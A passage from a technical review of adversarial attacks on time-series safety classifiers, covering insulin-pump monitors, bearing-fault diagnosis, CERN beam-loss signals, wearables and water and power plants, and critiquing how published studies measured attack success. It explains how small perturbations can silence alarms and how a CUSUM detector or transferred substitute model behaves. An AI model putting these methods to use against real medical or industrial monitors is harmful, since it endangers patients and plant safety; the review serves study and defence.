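The physical limits removed about three quarters of the error that a white-box attacker could inject, but the detector still caught no more than 2.3% of the attacks in the table. In the power grid, the limits removed 12% to 41% of the white-box error, and the detector caught none of the white-box attacks and 4% to 28% of the black-box ones. The limits reduced how far the attacker could falsify the readings much more than they reduced its chance of evading the detector.

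These results are limited because the detector learned to recognise anomalies that the researchers had made by adding random noise to normal readings, and because the water-plant test left out valves and pumps. It is also hard to explain why, with seven meters compromised, the detector caught 89.3% of the attacks by someone who knew all the readings but not the model, but only about 1% of those by someone who knew neither. Perhaps a perturbation that has to work for many possible readings depends less on the details of the attacker's substitute model and so transfers better.

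An attacker may be able to find the relations without engineering drawings. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) extracts linear relations from recordings of normal operation, including some from two water systems. But approximate relations may not be enough. Li and colleagues also tried an older method in which a neural network learns to make false readings look normal, and over 90% of its examples for the power grid still broke the physical constraints.

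*Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) states that nobody measures how far a strict conservation law shrinks the set of perturbations available to an attacker. The figures from *ConAML* come close to such a measurement, but they show only what one search method achieved within the limits, and a better search might achieve more.

### Overlapping windows and live attack

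An insulin monitor that classifies a sliding window of six readings, taken five minutes apart, uses each reading in six consecutive windows. If an attacker runs FGSM separately on each window, the attack may add ε to a reading in one window and subtract ε from the same reading in the next. An attacker who controls the monitor's software could make both changes by rewriting the whole window before each classification, but one who tampers with the sensor or its radio link could not, because the monitor has already stored the earlier value. Tests on recorded data that perturb each window independently therefore simulate the more powerful attacker, who controls the software.

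FGSM silenced the 300-input alarm from the previous section by lowering its score of 1.2 by 0.005 through each input. An attacker who starts perturbing a live signal can at first change only the newest reading on each of the six channels, which lowers the score by 0.03. If each channel's weight has the same sign at every time step, old perturbations keep lowering the score, and the alarm falls silent after 40 steps, provided the unperturbed score stays the same. If the weights alternate in sign from one step to the next, a change that lowers the score now will raise it one step later. The attacker can still prepare a sequence that silences the alarm for a single window, but in the next window those readings raise the score by about 1.4.

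*Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (2023) models an attacker who can change each item only once. At each step, its greedy attack treats earlier items as fixed and picks the best change to the newest item for the current window, ignoring the next window. Models with shorter windows were more robust in the paper's experiments, which makes sense because each altered item then affects fewer outputs.

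*Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2019) assumes an even weaker attacker, who observes only past data and can alter only future data, and so must choose a perturbation before knowing the reading it will change. Which assumption is realistic depends on the sampling rate. The slowest water-plant attack in *ConAML* took about 0.45 seconds to compute, which would be far too slow for a vibration sensor that takes thousands of readings a second but a negligible delay for a glucose sensor that takes one every five minutes.

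An attacker working in real time may also have limited storage and want to act rarely. Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) modelled this in *INTARG* with a fixed-size buffer that discards its oldest reading whenever a new one arrives. They attacked a neural network that forecasts household electricity use one step ahead, rather than a classifier. The attacker knows the model fully but perturbs only about 10% of time steps, choosing those where the model's prediction interval (the range in which the next value should fall) is among the widest tenth of recent intervals.

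They compared the selective attack with one that attacked at a similar rate but did not choose its moments. With FGSM at ε = 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, the forecast error on one dataset was 0.253 under the selective attack and 0.117 under the other. Across three attack methods, the largest ratio between the two errors was 2.17 on that dataset and 2.42 on a second. The ratio shrank as ε grew, falling to 1.25 for FGSM at 0.15 on the first dataset. The selective attacks also appeared harder to detect. For FGSM at ε = 0.05, a detector's F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms and is at most 1, was 0.165 for the selective attack and 0.369 for the other.

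These ratios probably do not measure the benefit of good timing. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues describe the chosen moments as those when the model is most confident, but a wide prediction interval normally means the model is uncertain. They also counted errors only at the attacked steps. Forecasts at uncertain moments tend to be worse anyway, and the results tables do not give the error at the same steps without an attack, so the perturbations may not account for all of the difference. The method also leaves the input clean at every step it does not select. If the windows overlap, readings altered in one window would have to return to their true values in the next, which someone tampering with a sensor could not arrange.

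### Jagged and smooth perturbations

In a photograph, the changes that FGSM makes disappear into the texture. On a smooth curve they can stand out, because neighbouring readings may move in opposite directions. Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Time series adversarial attacks*, measure roughness by averaging the square of

xₜ₋₁ − 2xₜ + xₜ₊₁

over the series. This expression is zero wherever the signal follows a straight line. Adding ε to every reading of a straight line leaves the roughness at zero, random signs raise it to 6ε² on average, and signs that alternate at every step raise it to 16ε².

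On smooth signals, the iterative attack BIM produced visible spikes and sawtooth patterns. Pialla and colleagues then designed a smooth attack that penalises differences between the changes made to neighbouring time steps. A small neural network trained to separate altered from original series was right 61.99% of the time for BIM and 54.53% for the smooth attack, compared with 50% for guessing. The detector did badly in both cases, so a pattern that is obvious on a plot may still be hard for a simple automatic check to find. The smooth attack also fooled the classifier less often than the same attack without the penalty.

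Tamura, Iwana and Lee (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing*, found a similar problem with recorded pen movements. At an ε of 0.1, on coordinates from −1 to 1, FGSM made the strokes visibly jittery. Their alternative inserts and deletes points along the stroke, which changes its timing but largely preserves its shape. On handwritten digits, it reduced the accuracy of a network it had not been designed against from 98.2% to 68.8%, while FGSM reduced it to 92.9%. The max norm is a poor measure of such an attack because a small shift in time can greatly change many individual values.

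Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) make nearly the opposite complaint in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification*. They argue that FGSM's perturbations contain too much low-frequency content, such as square waves that shift a whole stretch of the signal up or down, and that people notice these more easily than fast oscillations. Both patterns can occur, because FGSM shifts many readings together if the gradient keeps its sign across them and produces a jagged perturbation if the sign keeps changing. Both papers judge visibility from example plots and numerical measures rather than from tests with human viewers.

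According to a theorem by Gu and colleagues, FGSM is less effective than the scaled gradient when both perturbations have the same Euclidean length. This fits the earlier derivation, in which the scaled gradient was the best perturbation under a Euclidean limit and FGSM was the best under a max-norm limit. Either one can be much more effective than the other, depending on the limit. Suppose a window has 24 inputs, one with a gradient of 10 and the others with a gradient of 1.

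| Limit on the perturbation | Predicted rise, FGSM | Predicted rise, scaled gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length of 0.1 | 0.67 | 1.11 |
| Max norm of 0.1 | 3.3 | 1.23 |

The theorem needs a small correction, since the two methods tie when all the gradient's entries have the same size. The theorem relies on the linear approximation, as does the derivation of FGSM. In experiments with three datasets and three classifiers, the scaled gradient had the higher success rate in eight of the nine combinations, although the perturbations were not all the same length.

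According to a second theorem, the scaled gradient contains less low-frequency content than FGSM. The proof covers only the sum of the perturbation, which is its zero-frequency part, and assumes that the gradient's sign never changes. Extending the result to signals made up of several constant-sign stretches is invalid, because the stretches can cancel. With a gradient of (3, −1), for example, the two FGSM changes add up to zero, but the scaled-gradient changes do not. The paper's own measurements also contradict the theorem, since the scaled gradient had more low-frequency content than FGSM in six of the nine combinations.

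### What "imperceptible" should mean

Whether a person can see the perturbation is a reasonable test for photographs, but often nobody looks at the signal that enters a safety monitor. One alternative is to require that the perturbation stay below the sensor's noise. This limit differs from a fraction of the data's standard deviation, which Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh used to scale their random noise. For glucose, the standard deviation mostly reflects changes in the patient's glucose, which can be much larger than the sensor's error.

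A perturbation smaller than the sensor's error can differ from noise in its pattern. Suppose a sensor's random errors have a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL and an attacker adds 4 mg/dL to every reading. No single reading looks wrong, but if the errors are independent, averaging 100 readings, collected over a little more than eight hours, reduces the random part to 1 mg/dL. Comparing that average with a second sensor's would then reveal the shift.

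Another standard for a small perturbation, used by Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh, is that current error and attack detectors cannot find it. They mention rules about physical relations and the cumulative sum (CUSUM) test. A small ε does not guarantee this, because different detectors respond to different patterns. A CUSUM test adds up deviations from the expected value after subtracting an allowance from each, and resets to zero whenever the total would become negative. With an allowance of 3 mg/dL and an alarm level of 20, a constant shift of 4 mg/dL adds 1 at every step and reaches the alarm level after 20 steps, or 100 minutes. A perturbation that alternates between +4 and −4 never reaches it, because each −4 resets the total to zero. A check on the difference between successive readings is more likely to catch the alternating pattern, which changes that difference by 8 mg/dL at every step,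 than the constant shift, which changes it by 4 mg/dL only once. A claim that an attack is undetectable therefore means little unless it names the detectors.

Jia and colleagues use a third standard, that the perturbation must leave the physical effect unchanged. A plant in normal operation must stay normal, and an attack already under way must continue in the same way. This keeps the correct label fixed, which any test of misclassification needs. A large enough change to an image can fail this test, because it turns the image into a picture of something else. Pialla and colleagues checked for the same effect in time series by finding which class each altered series most resembled, and concluded that the true class had changed in three of the roughly twenty datasets they tested. That conclusion is less convincing for a sensor in a control system, where changing the reading does not change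 the physical state. A patient whose glucose is 58 mg/dL is still unsafe if the sensor reads 90, even if the altered window resembles a safe one.

The true state can still change later if a controller acts on the false reading, or at once if the attacker alters a command. Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh applied FGSM to control commands as well as sensor readings. If the attack changes only the monitor's copy of a command, the correct label stays the same because the pump still receives the original. If the pump also receives the altered command, "safe" may now be the correct label, and a test that counts it as an error would overstate the attack's success.

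## Experiments on recorded sensor data

Most of the evidence that FGSM works on sensor classifiers comes from recordings. Researchers train a classifier on one part of a dataset, perturb the windows in the other part and count how many predicted labels change. These tests take little effort to run, so they cover far more signals and network designs than simulators or testbeds do. The reported percentages are easy to misread because papers differ in what they perturb, how large the perturbation is and what they count as a success.

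### Eighty-five public datasets

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues tested attacks on the UCR archive, a public collection whose 85 datasets include engine noise, household electricity use and spectra of food samples. For each dataset, they trained a residual network, a convolutional network in which some connections skip layers, and attacked the test series with FGSM and the iterative method BIM. Both attacks had full access to the network and used ε = 0.1. Most series in the archive already have a standard deviation of 1, so each reading could move by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

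On average, FGSM reduced accuracy by 43.2% and BIM by 56.89%. The paper does not specify whether these are percentage points or fractions of the original accuracy, but the results for one dataset suggest percentage points. The test set of beef spectra has 30 series, and the reported reductions of 56.7% and 66.7% correspond to 17 and 20 of them. As a fraction of the original accuracy, a 56.7% reduction would be possible only if the classifier had labeled all 30 series correctly before the attack.

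Ismail Fawaz and colleagues computed each gradient from the network's prediction, without the test labels. If the network has already mislabelled a series, this attack pushes the series away from the wrong label and may correct the error. An attacker who knew the correct labels could therefore probably have lowered accuracy slightly more. Accuracy failed to fall on only one dataset, possibly for the same reason. That dataset was very small, and the network was right only 30% of the time on it before the attack.

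FordA is the dataset closest to fault diagnosis. Each series contains 500 measurements of engine noise, from which the network predicts whether the vehicle has a particular symptom. FGSM reduced accuracy by 57.9% and BIM by 70.2%. If these are percentage points, accuracy was at most 42.1% after FGSM and 29.8% after BIM, both below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The overshoot described earlier also occurs on FordA. When Ismail Fawaz and colleagues raised ε, BIM reduced accuracy to almost zero, while FGSM's perturbations stopped fooling the network.

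Short series were harder to attack, as expected if the attack works by adding up many small changes. The shortest in the archive are 24-point records of Italian power demand, which the network sorts into winter and summer months. They were the second hardest dataset for both attacks. In the paper's plotted example, FGSM changed the label only when ε reached 0.3. The input to a monitor that reads six time steps of a few channels is closer in size to these records than to FordA, so the average reductions may exaggerate the monitor's vulnerability.

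The datasets differ in many ways besides length, and some of these could also explain the results. Three of the six datasets that were hardest to attack were artificial, and Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suggest that their classes were designed to differ in ways that small perturbations can't hide. A cleaner test would shorten the windows of a single dataset and train a new network at each length.

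### Bearing vibration

In *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, Chen and Yan (2021) attacked classifiers that detect damaged bearings. Their data, the most widely used public recordings for this task, came from a test rig at Case Western Reserve University. Each classifier distinguishes a healthy bearing from nine kinds of damage: three sizes of fault, each on the inner ring, the outer ring or a ball. Each input is a window of 2,048 readings, about 0.17 seconds of vibration at 12,000 readings a second, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

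They trained six networks, all of which exceeded 99% accuracy without an attack. The table gives the average percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Network | FGSM, any wrong label | PGD, any wrong label | FGSM, chosen label | PGD, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WDCNN (wide first layer) | 97.50 | 99.90 | 15.85 | 29.55 |
| LeNet | 79.95 | 99.95 | 0.05 | 9.95 |
| Deep residual network | 92.25 | 95.20 | 20.30 | 31.25 |
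| AlexNet | 65.80 | 96.40 | 12.75 | 96.50 |
| One-dimensional convolutional | 85.55 | 94.25 | 19.45 | 0 |
| BiLSTM (recurrent) | 81.45 | 92.15 | 1.35 | 5.45 |

In the table, PGD has much higher success rates than FGSM when any wrong label counts as a success, but its perturbations were also larger, so the rates are not evidence that it searches better. Chen and Yan give no ε. They report a "cost", the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the signal's energy to the perturbation's energy, so a higher value means a smaller perturbation. Against WDCNN the value was 1.72 for FGSM and 0.73 for PGD, which means the signal had about 52 times as much energy as the FGSM perturbation but only about 5 times as much as the PGD perturbation. Across the six networks, PGD's perturbations had between 5 and 13 times as much energy as FGSM's in the untargeted tests.

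Even the FGSM perturbations were not tiny, since an energy ratio of 52 means that the perturbation had about 14% of the signal's amplitude. The rescaled signals lie between 0 and 1, so their average level adds to their energy, and the perturbation was even larger relative to the vibration itself.

For safety, it matters which wrong label the classifier gives. A technician will still inspect the bearing if the classifier mistakes a damaged ball for a damaged outer ring, but the machine keeps running if it reports a damaged bearing as healthy. Chen and Yan's dataset has the same number of windows for each of the ten conditions, so nine windows in ten come from damaged bearings, and most of the errors in the untargeted columns could be confusions between types of damage. The wrong labels clustered in four classes, all of them faults. Chen and Yan also expect that attacks would rarely make faulty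 signals pass as normal, since normal signals look clearly different. Success rates of 66% to 98% are therefore a poor measure of how often FGSM could hide a damaged bearing.

The targeted results are closer to what an attacker would need. FGSM's targeted success rate never exceeded about 20%, while PGD's reached 96.50% against AlexNet but no more than 31.25% against the other classifiers. The averages combine attacks aimed at "normal" with attacks aimed at another fault, so how often either method hides damage remains unclear.

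### Beam-loss signals at CERN

Fink and colleagues tested CERN's network against perturbations no larger than plausible sensor noise. The network takes as input up to 630 time steps from the two beam-loss monitors and classifies the crystal as channelling particles into the absorber, partly channelling them at an undesirable angle, or not channelling them at all. It correctly classified 93.9% of 296 test windows without perturbations.

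Fink and colleagues used PGD rather than FGSM. Most of the perturbation had to follow the same pattern in both channels, because changes in the beam affect both monitors at once. A smaller part could differ between channels, to represent electronic noise. The shared part was limited to 0.10 and the separate part to 0.02 of each channel's standard deviation, as a cautious upper bound on plausible fluctuations. With these limits, the attack failed to change the label for 79.4% of windows. This figure was 87.2% with the limits halved and 39.2% with them doubled.

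Fink and colleagues ran PGD with the same settings in two software libraries, Foolbox and ART. Foolbox left 79.4% of windows unchanged and ART 83.8%, a difference of about 13 windows. The measured robustness therefore depends partly on the software.

The study's most useful finding for other tests on recorded data is that an attack tool applied directly to the network can create inputs that the deployed system's preprocessing would never produce. The system rescales each window separately to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then adds zeros at the front to bring it up to 630 steps. The tool can change the added zeros, which no sensor could do, and can shift the mean of the rescaled window away from 0.

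Fink and colleagues measured how much less robust these impossible perturbations made the classifier look. When the ART attack could alter the added zeros, only 71.6% of windows appeared to withstand it, but the figure was 91.9% after they passed its perturbations through the real preprocessing. For an attack that ignored both the zeros and the rescaling, the same check raised the figure from 9.5% to 76.7%.

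They note that separate rescaling of windows is standard in time-series classification. The same objection applies to the archive results of Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, since most of those series were rescaled before the attack. In a system that rescales each incoming window, part of the perturbation would disappear or change size before it reached the network. It is hard to say how much this would reduce the average of 43.2%, because that depends on how often the positive and negative signs in a perturbation balance out.

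Fink and colleagues also addressed overlapping windows. They searched for one fixed perturbation of a recorded scan that would mislead the network in 16 consecutive windows. Each altered reading had to keep the same value in every window that included it. The perturbation changed the label from channelling to partial channelling in all 16 windows. Such a run of errors could mislead even operators who look for trends. However, they demonstrated this on only one scan, and their search could use the whole recording, including readings that a live attacker would not yet have seen.

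### Wearable motion sensors and a misattributed figure

Wearable devices use accelerometers and gyroscopes to recognise activities such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs. Kurniawan, Putra and colleagues (2026) write in the abstract of *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, a survey of 127 papers, that FGSM reduced the accuracy of one such activity classifier from 95.1% to 3.4%. They present this as evidence of severe vulnerability.

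The 3.4% figure comes from Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2019), *Adar*, whose abstract attributes it to "simple evasion attacks" without naming FGSM. In an online article also titled *Adar*, Sah explains that the work compared FGSM with BIM and with a one-step attack aimed at a chosen label. Neither the abstract nor the article specifies which method produced the figure or the ε used, so it is safer to attribute it to a gradient attack than to FGSM.

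There is a larger problem with using this experiment as evidence about sensors. The network that fell to 3.4% took as input 561 features computed from each 2.56-second window of sensor readings, and the attack changed those features directly. An attacker who tampers with an accelerometer can change the features only by changing the readings. Many such features depend on one another, so changing them directly can produce combinations that no set of readings could have. For example, if one feature is a signal's average and another is its maximum, an attack could raise the average above the maximum.

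The study's second network, a convolutional one, read the raw signal instead of computed features. Its accuracy fell from 93.1% to 16.8%, about the same as guessing among six activities. Sah reports that the iterative method reduced this network's accuracy the most at any given ε, so the 16.8% probably isn't an FGSM result either. Sah also suggests that the convolutional network is the more robust of the two. That doesn't follow from the accuracies, because the same ε isn't a comparable change in a computed feature and an accelerometer reading.

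### Attacks computed on another model

All of these attacks used the target network's gradient. Attacks that rely on transferability, such as the substitute-model attacks on insulin-pump monitors, use another model's gradient.

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues tested whether the perturbations transfer between networks by giving a second convolutional network the series they had perturbed for the residual network. Its accuracy fell by 38.2% with the FGSM perturbations and by 42.8% with the BIM ones. FGSM kept about 88% of the effect it had on the residual network and BIM about 75%, which fits the earlier finding on images that single-step perturbations transfer comparatively well. The conditions favoured the attacker, though, because both networks had the same training data and both designs came from the same earlier paper.

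Whether an FGSM attack transfers depends on how well the substitute model predicts the sign of each change. FGSM lowered the 300-input alarm's score from 1.2 to −0.3 because every change had the right sign. An attacker who computes the signs on a substitute model will get some of them wrong, and each wrong sign raises the score by as much as the right one would have lowered it.

| Signs that match the real alarm | Change in score | New score | Does the alarm sound? |
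|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −1.5 | −0.3 | No |
| 95% | −1.35 | −0.15 | No |
| 80% | −0.9 | +0.3 | Yes |
| 50% | 0 | +1.2 | Yes |
| 0% | +1.5 | +2.7 | Yes, with more confidence |

The substitute model's weights need to have mostly the same signs as the target's, but their sizes can differ. Models trained on similar data are likely to share many signs, but this agreement can disappear when the data come from a different sensor position. For example, if someone wears an accelerometer upside down, positive readings become negative, and a perturbation computed for the old orientation may push the score the wrong way.

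Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020), in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, tested whether adversarial examples transfer between models, people, body positions and datasets. They used three sets of accelerometer recordings: UCI, from 30 people with a phone at the waist; MHEALTH, from 10 people with sensors on the chest, wrist and ankle; and Daily Log, from 7 people going about their daily lives. They cut all three into windows of 128 readings and rescaled the values to between −1 and 1.

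Perturbations were computed on a neural network and then applied to five other kinds of classifier trained on the same data. With FGSM, the other classifiers mislabelled between 81% and 87% of the perturbed UCI windows. One of them was a decision tree, which has no useful gradient, so a model isn't safe just because an attacker can't differentiate it. But the test favoured the attacker, because the classifiers took 45 computed features as input instead of raw signals, and an ε of 0.5 allowed every feature to move by a quarter of its full range. The reported success score also counts windows that a classifier would have mislabelled without an attack, which made up 24% of the test set for the support vector classifier.

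**Between people.** Here both networks read the raw signal, and each was trained on a different half of the participants. Untargeted perturbations transferred well for UCI and MHEALTH, and less well for Daily Log. Targeted perturbations, meant to produce a chosen label, failed on all three. The networks also generalized worst to unfamiliar people on Daily Log, where the target network correctly labelled only 34% of the windows from the other half, compared with 62% for UCI and 81% for MHEALTH.

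**Between body positions.** The 0% to 80% range in targeted success comes largely from this test. Perturbations computed for a wrist sensor made a chest network output "sitting" in up to 80% of cases, while those computed for the chest and applied to the ankle, or computed for the ankle and applied to the wrist, almost never produced the chosen label. Sah and Ghasemzadeh attribute the difference to the wrist and chest being close together.

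That explanation is doubtful. The chest network correctly labelled only 24% of unperturbed wrist windows, hardly better than the 19% and 20% in the two pairings where targeted attacks failed. If closeness made the signals similar, the difference should have been larger. A network given signals from the wrong part of the body may favour one label, and a high targeted score could then reflect that bias rather than a successful transfer.

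The untargeted scores for body positions are also hard to interpret. The ankle network mislabelled 81% of chest windows before any attack, yet attacks from the chest scored only 0% to 40% on it. The paper's definition counts every wrong label, so even a negligible perturbation should have scored around 81%. The scores in this test must therefore measure something else, perhaps how often a perturbation changed the label the network first gave.

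**Between datasets.** The table shows the success rate of untargeted FGSM, in percent, on the network that supplied the gradient and on the network that received the perturbation.

| ε | UCI network (source) | MHEALTH network (target) | Daily Log network (source) | UCI network (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 74.09 | 0.11 | 69.53 | 11.80 |
| 0.25 | 84.15 | 0.85 | 91.92 | 27.88 |
| 0.5 | 87.65 | 11.96 | 94.42 | 51.20 |
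| 0.9 | 89.74 | 36.15 | 90.84 | 82.52 |

At ε = 0.1, the attack succeeded about 70% of the time on the network it was computed on, but it almost never transferred from UCI to MHEALTH and rarely from Daily Log to UCI. Transfer became common only at values of ε that allow every reading to move by a quarter or nearly half of the full range. Random noise of that size might also change many labels, so without a comparison with random noise, the lower rows of the table are weak evidence of transfer.

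The attacks that did best on the network they were built on did not transfer best to the other network. At ε = 0.5, BIM fooled the Daily Log network 99.48% of the time but the UCI network only 33.43% of the time, less than FGSM's 51.20%. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, succeeded 100% of the time on the source network and about 6% of the time on the target. This is probably because a perturbation that only just crosses one network's boundary fails if the other network's boundary lies a little further away.

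Sah and Ghasemzadeh attribute the decline to networks sharing fewer non-robust features as their training data become less similar. Networks trained on similar data learn many of the same features, so a perturbation that exploits them in one network also works on another. To test this, they measured how accurately each target network labelled the source's unperturbed windows and how often targeted BIM attacks transferred to it. They report that the two rise together.

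The general explanation is plausible and agrees with the table of matching signs. However, "directly proportional" is too strong a description of the relationship, because body positions with similar accuracies had very different targeted success rates. In practice, a public dataset of the same kind of signal may not be enough for an attacker. The substitute model probably needs data from a similar sensor, in a similar place, with similar processing.

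Success rates for untargeted and targeted attacks on an activity classifier do not apply directly to a safety monitor with two labels. Having several wrong labels makes an untargeted attack easier than it would be with only one, since any of them counts as success, but makes a targeted attack harder because it has to reach a particular label.

### Newer attacks and newer networks

*GENADA*, from August 2026, replaces FGSM's gradient computation with a second neural network, a generator, that takes a window and outputs a perturbation for it. The generator learns to make the target classifier give the wrong label, while the classifier itself stays fixed. After training, perturbing a new window takes only a forward pass through the generator.

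The paper describes the setting as black-box, but in the basic version every training step needs the target's gradient. Another version first collects perturbations from an iterative attack, then trains the generator to imitate them, so it needs access to the target only for the initial attack.

The experiments tested the attacks on three kinds of model, using three archive datasets with two labels each. The models were a recurrent network (LSTM), a convolutional network (ResCNN) and PatchTST, which adapts the transformer design behind current language models to time series. With ε between 0.3 and 0.4, the attacks changed the following percentages of labels, averaged here over the three datasets.

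| Target | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | GENADA | Iterative GENADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 57.3 | 60.2 | 56.2 | 73.5 |
| PatchTST | 62.9 | 84.5 | 79.5 | 79.3 |
| ResCNN | 22.4 | 94.8 | 76.7 | 68.2 |

The convolutional network looked by far the most robust under FGSM but was the most vulnerable under the iterative attack. On the GunPoint dataset, FGSM changed 6.4% of its labels and the iterative attack changed 98.9%. FGSM probably overshot, as on FordA, because these values of ε are three to four times the value Ismail Fawaz and colleagues used for their averages. Testing with FGSM alone can therefore overstate the robustness of network designs and rank them in the wrong order.

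FGSM changed more of the transformer's labels than it did for either of the older designs, and the other attacks changed around 80% or more of the transformer's labels.

An iterative attack can also fail. On PowerCons, a dataset of household power consumption, one such attack changed only 11.3% of the LSTM's labels, while FGSM changed 36.1% and iterative GENADA changed 67.4%. An iterative attack doing worse than FGSM is the warning sign mentioned earlier of masked gradients or a badly configured attack, and GENADA's result confirms that harmful perturbations existed. It is therefore sensible to run several attacks and keep the worst result for each window.

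GENADA outperforms FGSM, but by less than the averages suggest. For each combination of dataset and target, the table compares the best result from several generator designs with a single FGSM attempt. Even so, FGSM changed more labels than single-step GENADA in three of the nine combinations. The three test sets are also small, with 150 to 370 series each.

The scaled-gradient and handwriting attacks described earlier also tended to outperform FGSM, so a current evaluation that uses only FGSM is incomplete. FGSM is still useful as a quick check, because a classifier that fails it at a realistic ε has a problem.

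### What accuracy on archived data leaves out

Overall accuracy counts every error equally, so it can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose a monitor classifies 1,000 windows, of which 50 are unsafe. An attack that changes all 50 to "safe" removes every warning but lowers accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. An attack that causes false alarms on 500 safe windows hides no hazards but lowers accuracy by up to 50 points, so it would look ten times as serious in a results table.

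Archived datasets make this harder to notice because their class proportions are often unrealistic. Chen and Yan used as many windows for each fault as for a healthy bearing, although a working machine is healthy most of the time. Sah and Ghasemzadeh selected their Daily Log windows so that every activity appeared equally often. Reporting missed alarms and false alarms separately would solve much of the problem with no extra work.

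Researchers in these studies also applied the perturbations only to recorded data. Kurniawan and colleagues found that digital attacks typically succeed 85% to 98% of the time. They found confirmed attacks on physical equipment only for Wi-Fi and radar sensing, with success rates of 70% to 97%, and no physical validation for wearable motion sensors. An attacker working through the sensor would have to move or disturb an accelerometer precisely enough to change each of 128 successive readings by the intended amount. Software that alters the readings after the sensor has recorded them could do this far more easily.

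The recordings also do not show the consequences of a wrong label. The FordA series do not show whether an engine with a missed symptom later failed, and the network's label has no effect on how the bearing in Chen and Yan's data turns.

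## Tests in simulated control loops, water-plant testbeds and a test vehicle

Researchers have tested attacks in settings closer to real control systems, including simulated insulin pumps, small water plants and a car in city traffic, to find out whether a wrong label changes what the equipment does. In the main study of each kind, however, the attacked model's output was never sent to the equipment. Few studies from 2025 and 2026 let an attacked model control anything, and those that did measured steering, voltage or a simulator's safety penalty rather than injury or damage.

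### Insulin-pump monitors

Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh took their data from two simulated insulin systems. One combined OpenAPS, an open-source controller, with the Glucosym patient simulator. The other combined a simpler controller, known as basal-bolus, with the UVA-Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for preclinical testing. Together, the simulators covered 20 patient profiles, and 8,800 runs of each system produced 1.32 million samples.

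They trained two kinds of monitor: a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a plain feedforward network, and an LSTM, which reads the six time steps in order and carries information from one to the next. They applied FGSM to the stored windows with ε between 0.01 and 0.2 and measured the *robustness error*, the share of windows whose label changed. This measure combines missed alarms with false alarms and also includes labels that change from wrong to right.

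The LSTM was more vulnerable, with a robustness error of about 0.47 under the white-box attack, meaning that nearly half of its labels changed. Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh suggest that perturbations accumulate in the LSTM's memory as it reads the sequence. In their example, a tiny change turned a confident "unsafe" into a confident "safe" when the controller had ordered the pump to keep its current rate. The missed alarm would have let the pump continue at that rate.

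Both monitors changed more labels under FGSM than under random noise, even though the noise had a standard deviation up to that of the data. The comparison somewhat favours FGSM, because the noise affected only the sensor readings, while FGSM also altered the control commands.

Attacks were less effective without access to the monitor's parameters. Perturbations computed on a substitute MLP produced a robustness error below 0.23 in the LSTM monitor, about half the white-box figure, and had very little effect on the ordinary MLP monitor. The weak effect on the MLP monitor is surprising because the substitute was also an MLP, and perturbations usually transfer best between similar networks.

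### A loss term that encodes safety rules

Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh tried to make the monitors more robust by teaching them medical knowledge. They wrote 12 rules that describe unsafe commands. According to one, it is unsafe not to stop insulin when glucose is below 70 mg/dL. According to another, it is unsafe to reduce insulin when glucose is above target and rising while insulin on board is falling. They then added a term to the training loss:

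loss = ordinary loss + w · |p − r|

Here p is the monitor's output, r is 1 if any rule classes the command as unsafe and 0 otherwise, and w sets how much the rules count. Suppose glucose is 65 mg/dL, the pump is still delivering insulin, and w is 0.5. The extra loss is 0.35 if the monitor gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.3, and 0.05 if it gives a probability of 0.9. Training therefore pushes the monitor to agree with the rules, even when the recorded run ended without a hazard.

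This term reduced the robustness error by up to 54.2% on average under FGSM and by up to 22.2% under random noise. This may be because the rules depend on broad relations, such as whether glucose is above target, which a small perturbation rarely changes. The protection should be weaker when glucose is close to the target or almost steady, because a small change can then reverse the rule's result.

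The table gives each monitor's F1 score without an attack, which reflects both missed hazards and false alarms.

| Monitor | OpenAPS with Glucosym | Basal-bolus with UVA-Padova |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| MLP | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| MLP trained with rules | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| LSTM | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| LSTM trained with rules | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh conclude that the rules improve robustness without sacrificing accuracy. That is true of the MLP, which improved in both systems. The LSTM's accuracy fell by only one percentage point, but its F1 score, which matters more than accuracy when most commands are safe, fell by 0.07 and 0.05. This drop isn't surprising, because the rules alone were a much worse monitor than the LSTM that learned from them.

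It is also unclear how much of the 54.2% is real robustness. FGSM was the only gradient attack in the study, and a network can resist FGSM by masking its gradients, as the image experiments showed. In the substitute-model test, the rule term reduced the error to less than a tenth of its original value. This is some evidence against masking, because the perturbations were computed on another network and did not use the target's gradients. But the attack was weak to begin with, so an iterative attack would be a better test.

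### From a wrong label to dangerous glucose

Because the perturbations came after the simulations had ended, none of the wrong labels affected a simulated patient. The simulators could have shown such effects. In the earlier study by Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, which built this testbed, each run covered 150 steps, or about 12 hours, without meals or exercise. The researchers introduced faults into the controller, let the simulated patient respond, and decided from the patient's glucose whether a hazard had occurred. For a glucose level G in mg/dL, they calculated

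risk = 10 × (1.509 × [(ln G)^1.084 − 5.381])²

The risk is zero at about 112 mg/dL and rises faster below that level than above it. They averaged the low-glucose and high-glucose risks separately over a window such as an hour, and called the window hazardous if the low average exceeded 5 or the high average exceeded 9 and kept increasing. A steady glucose of about 77 mg/dL gives a low average of 5, and a steady glucose of about 187 mg/dL gives a high average of 9.

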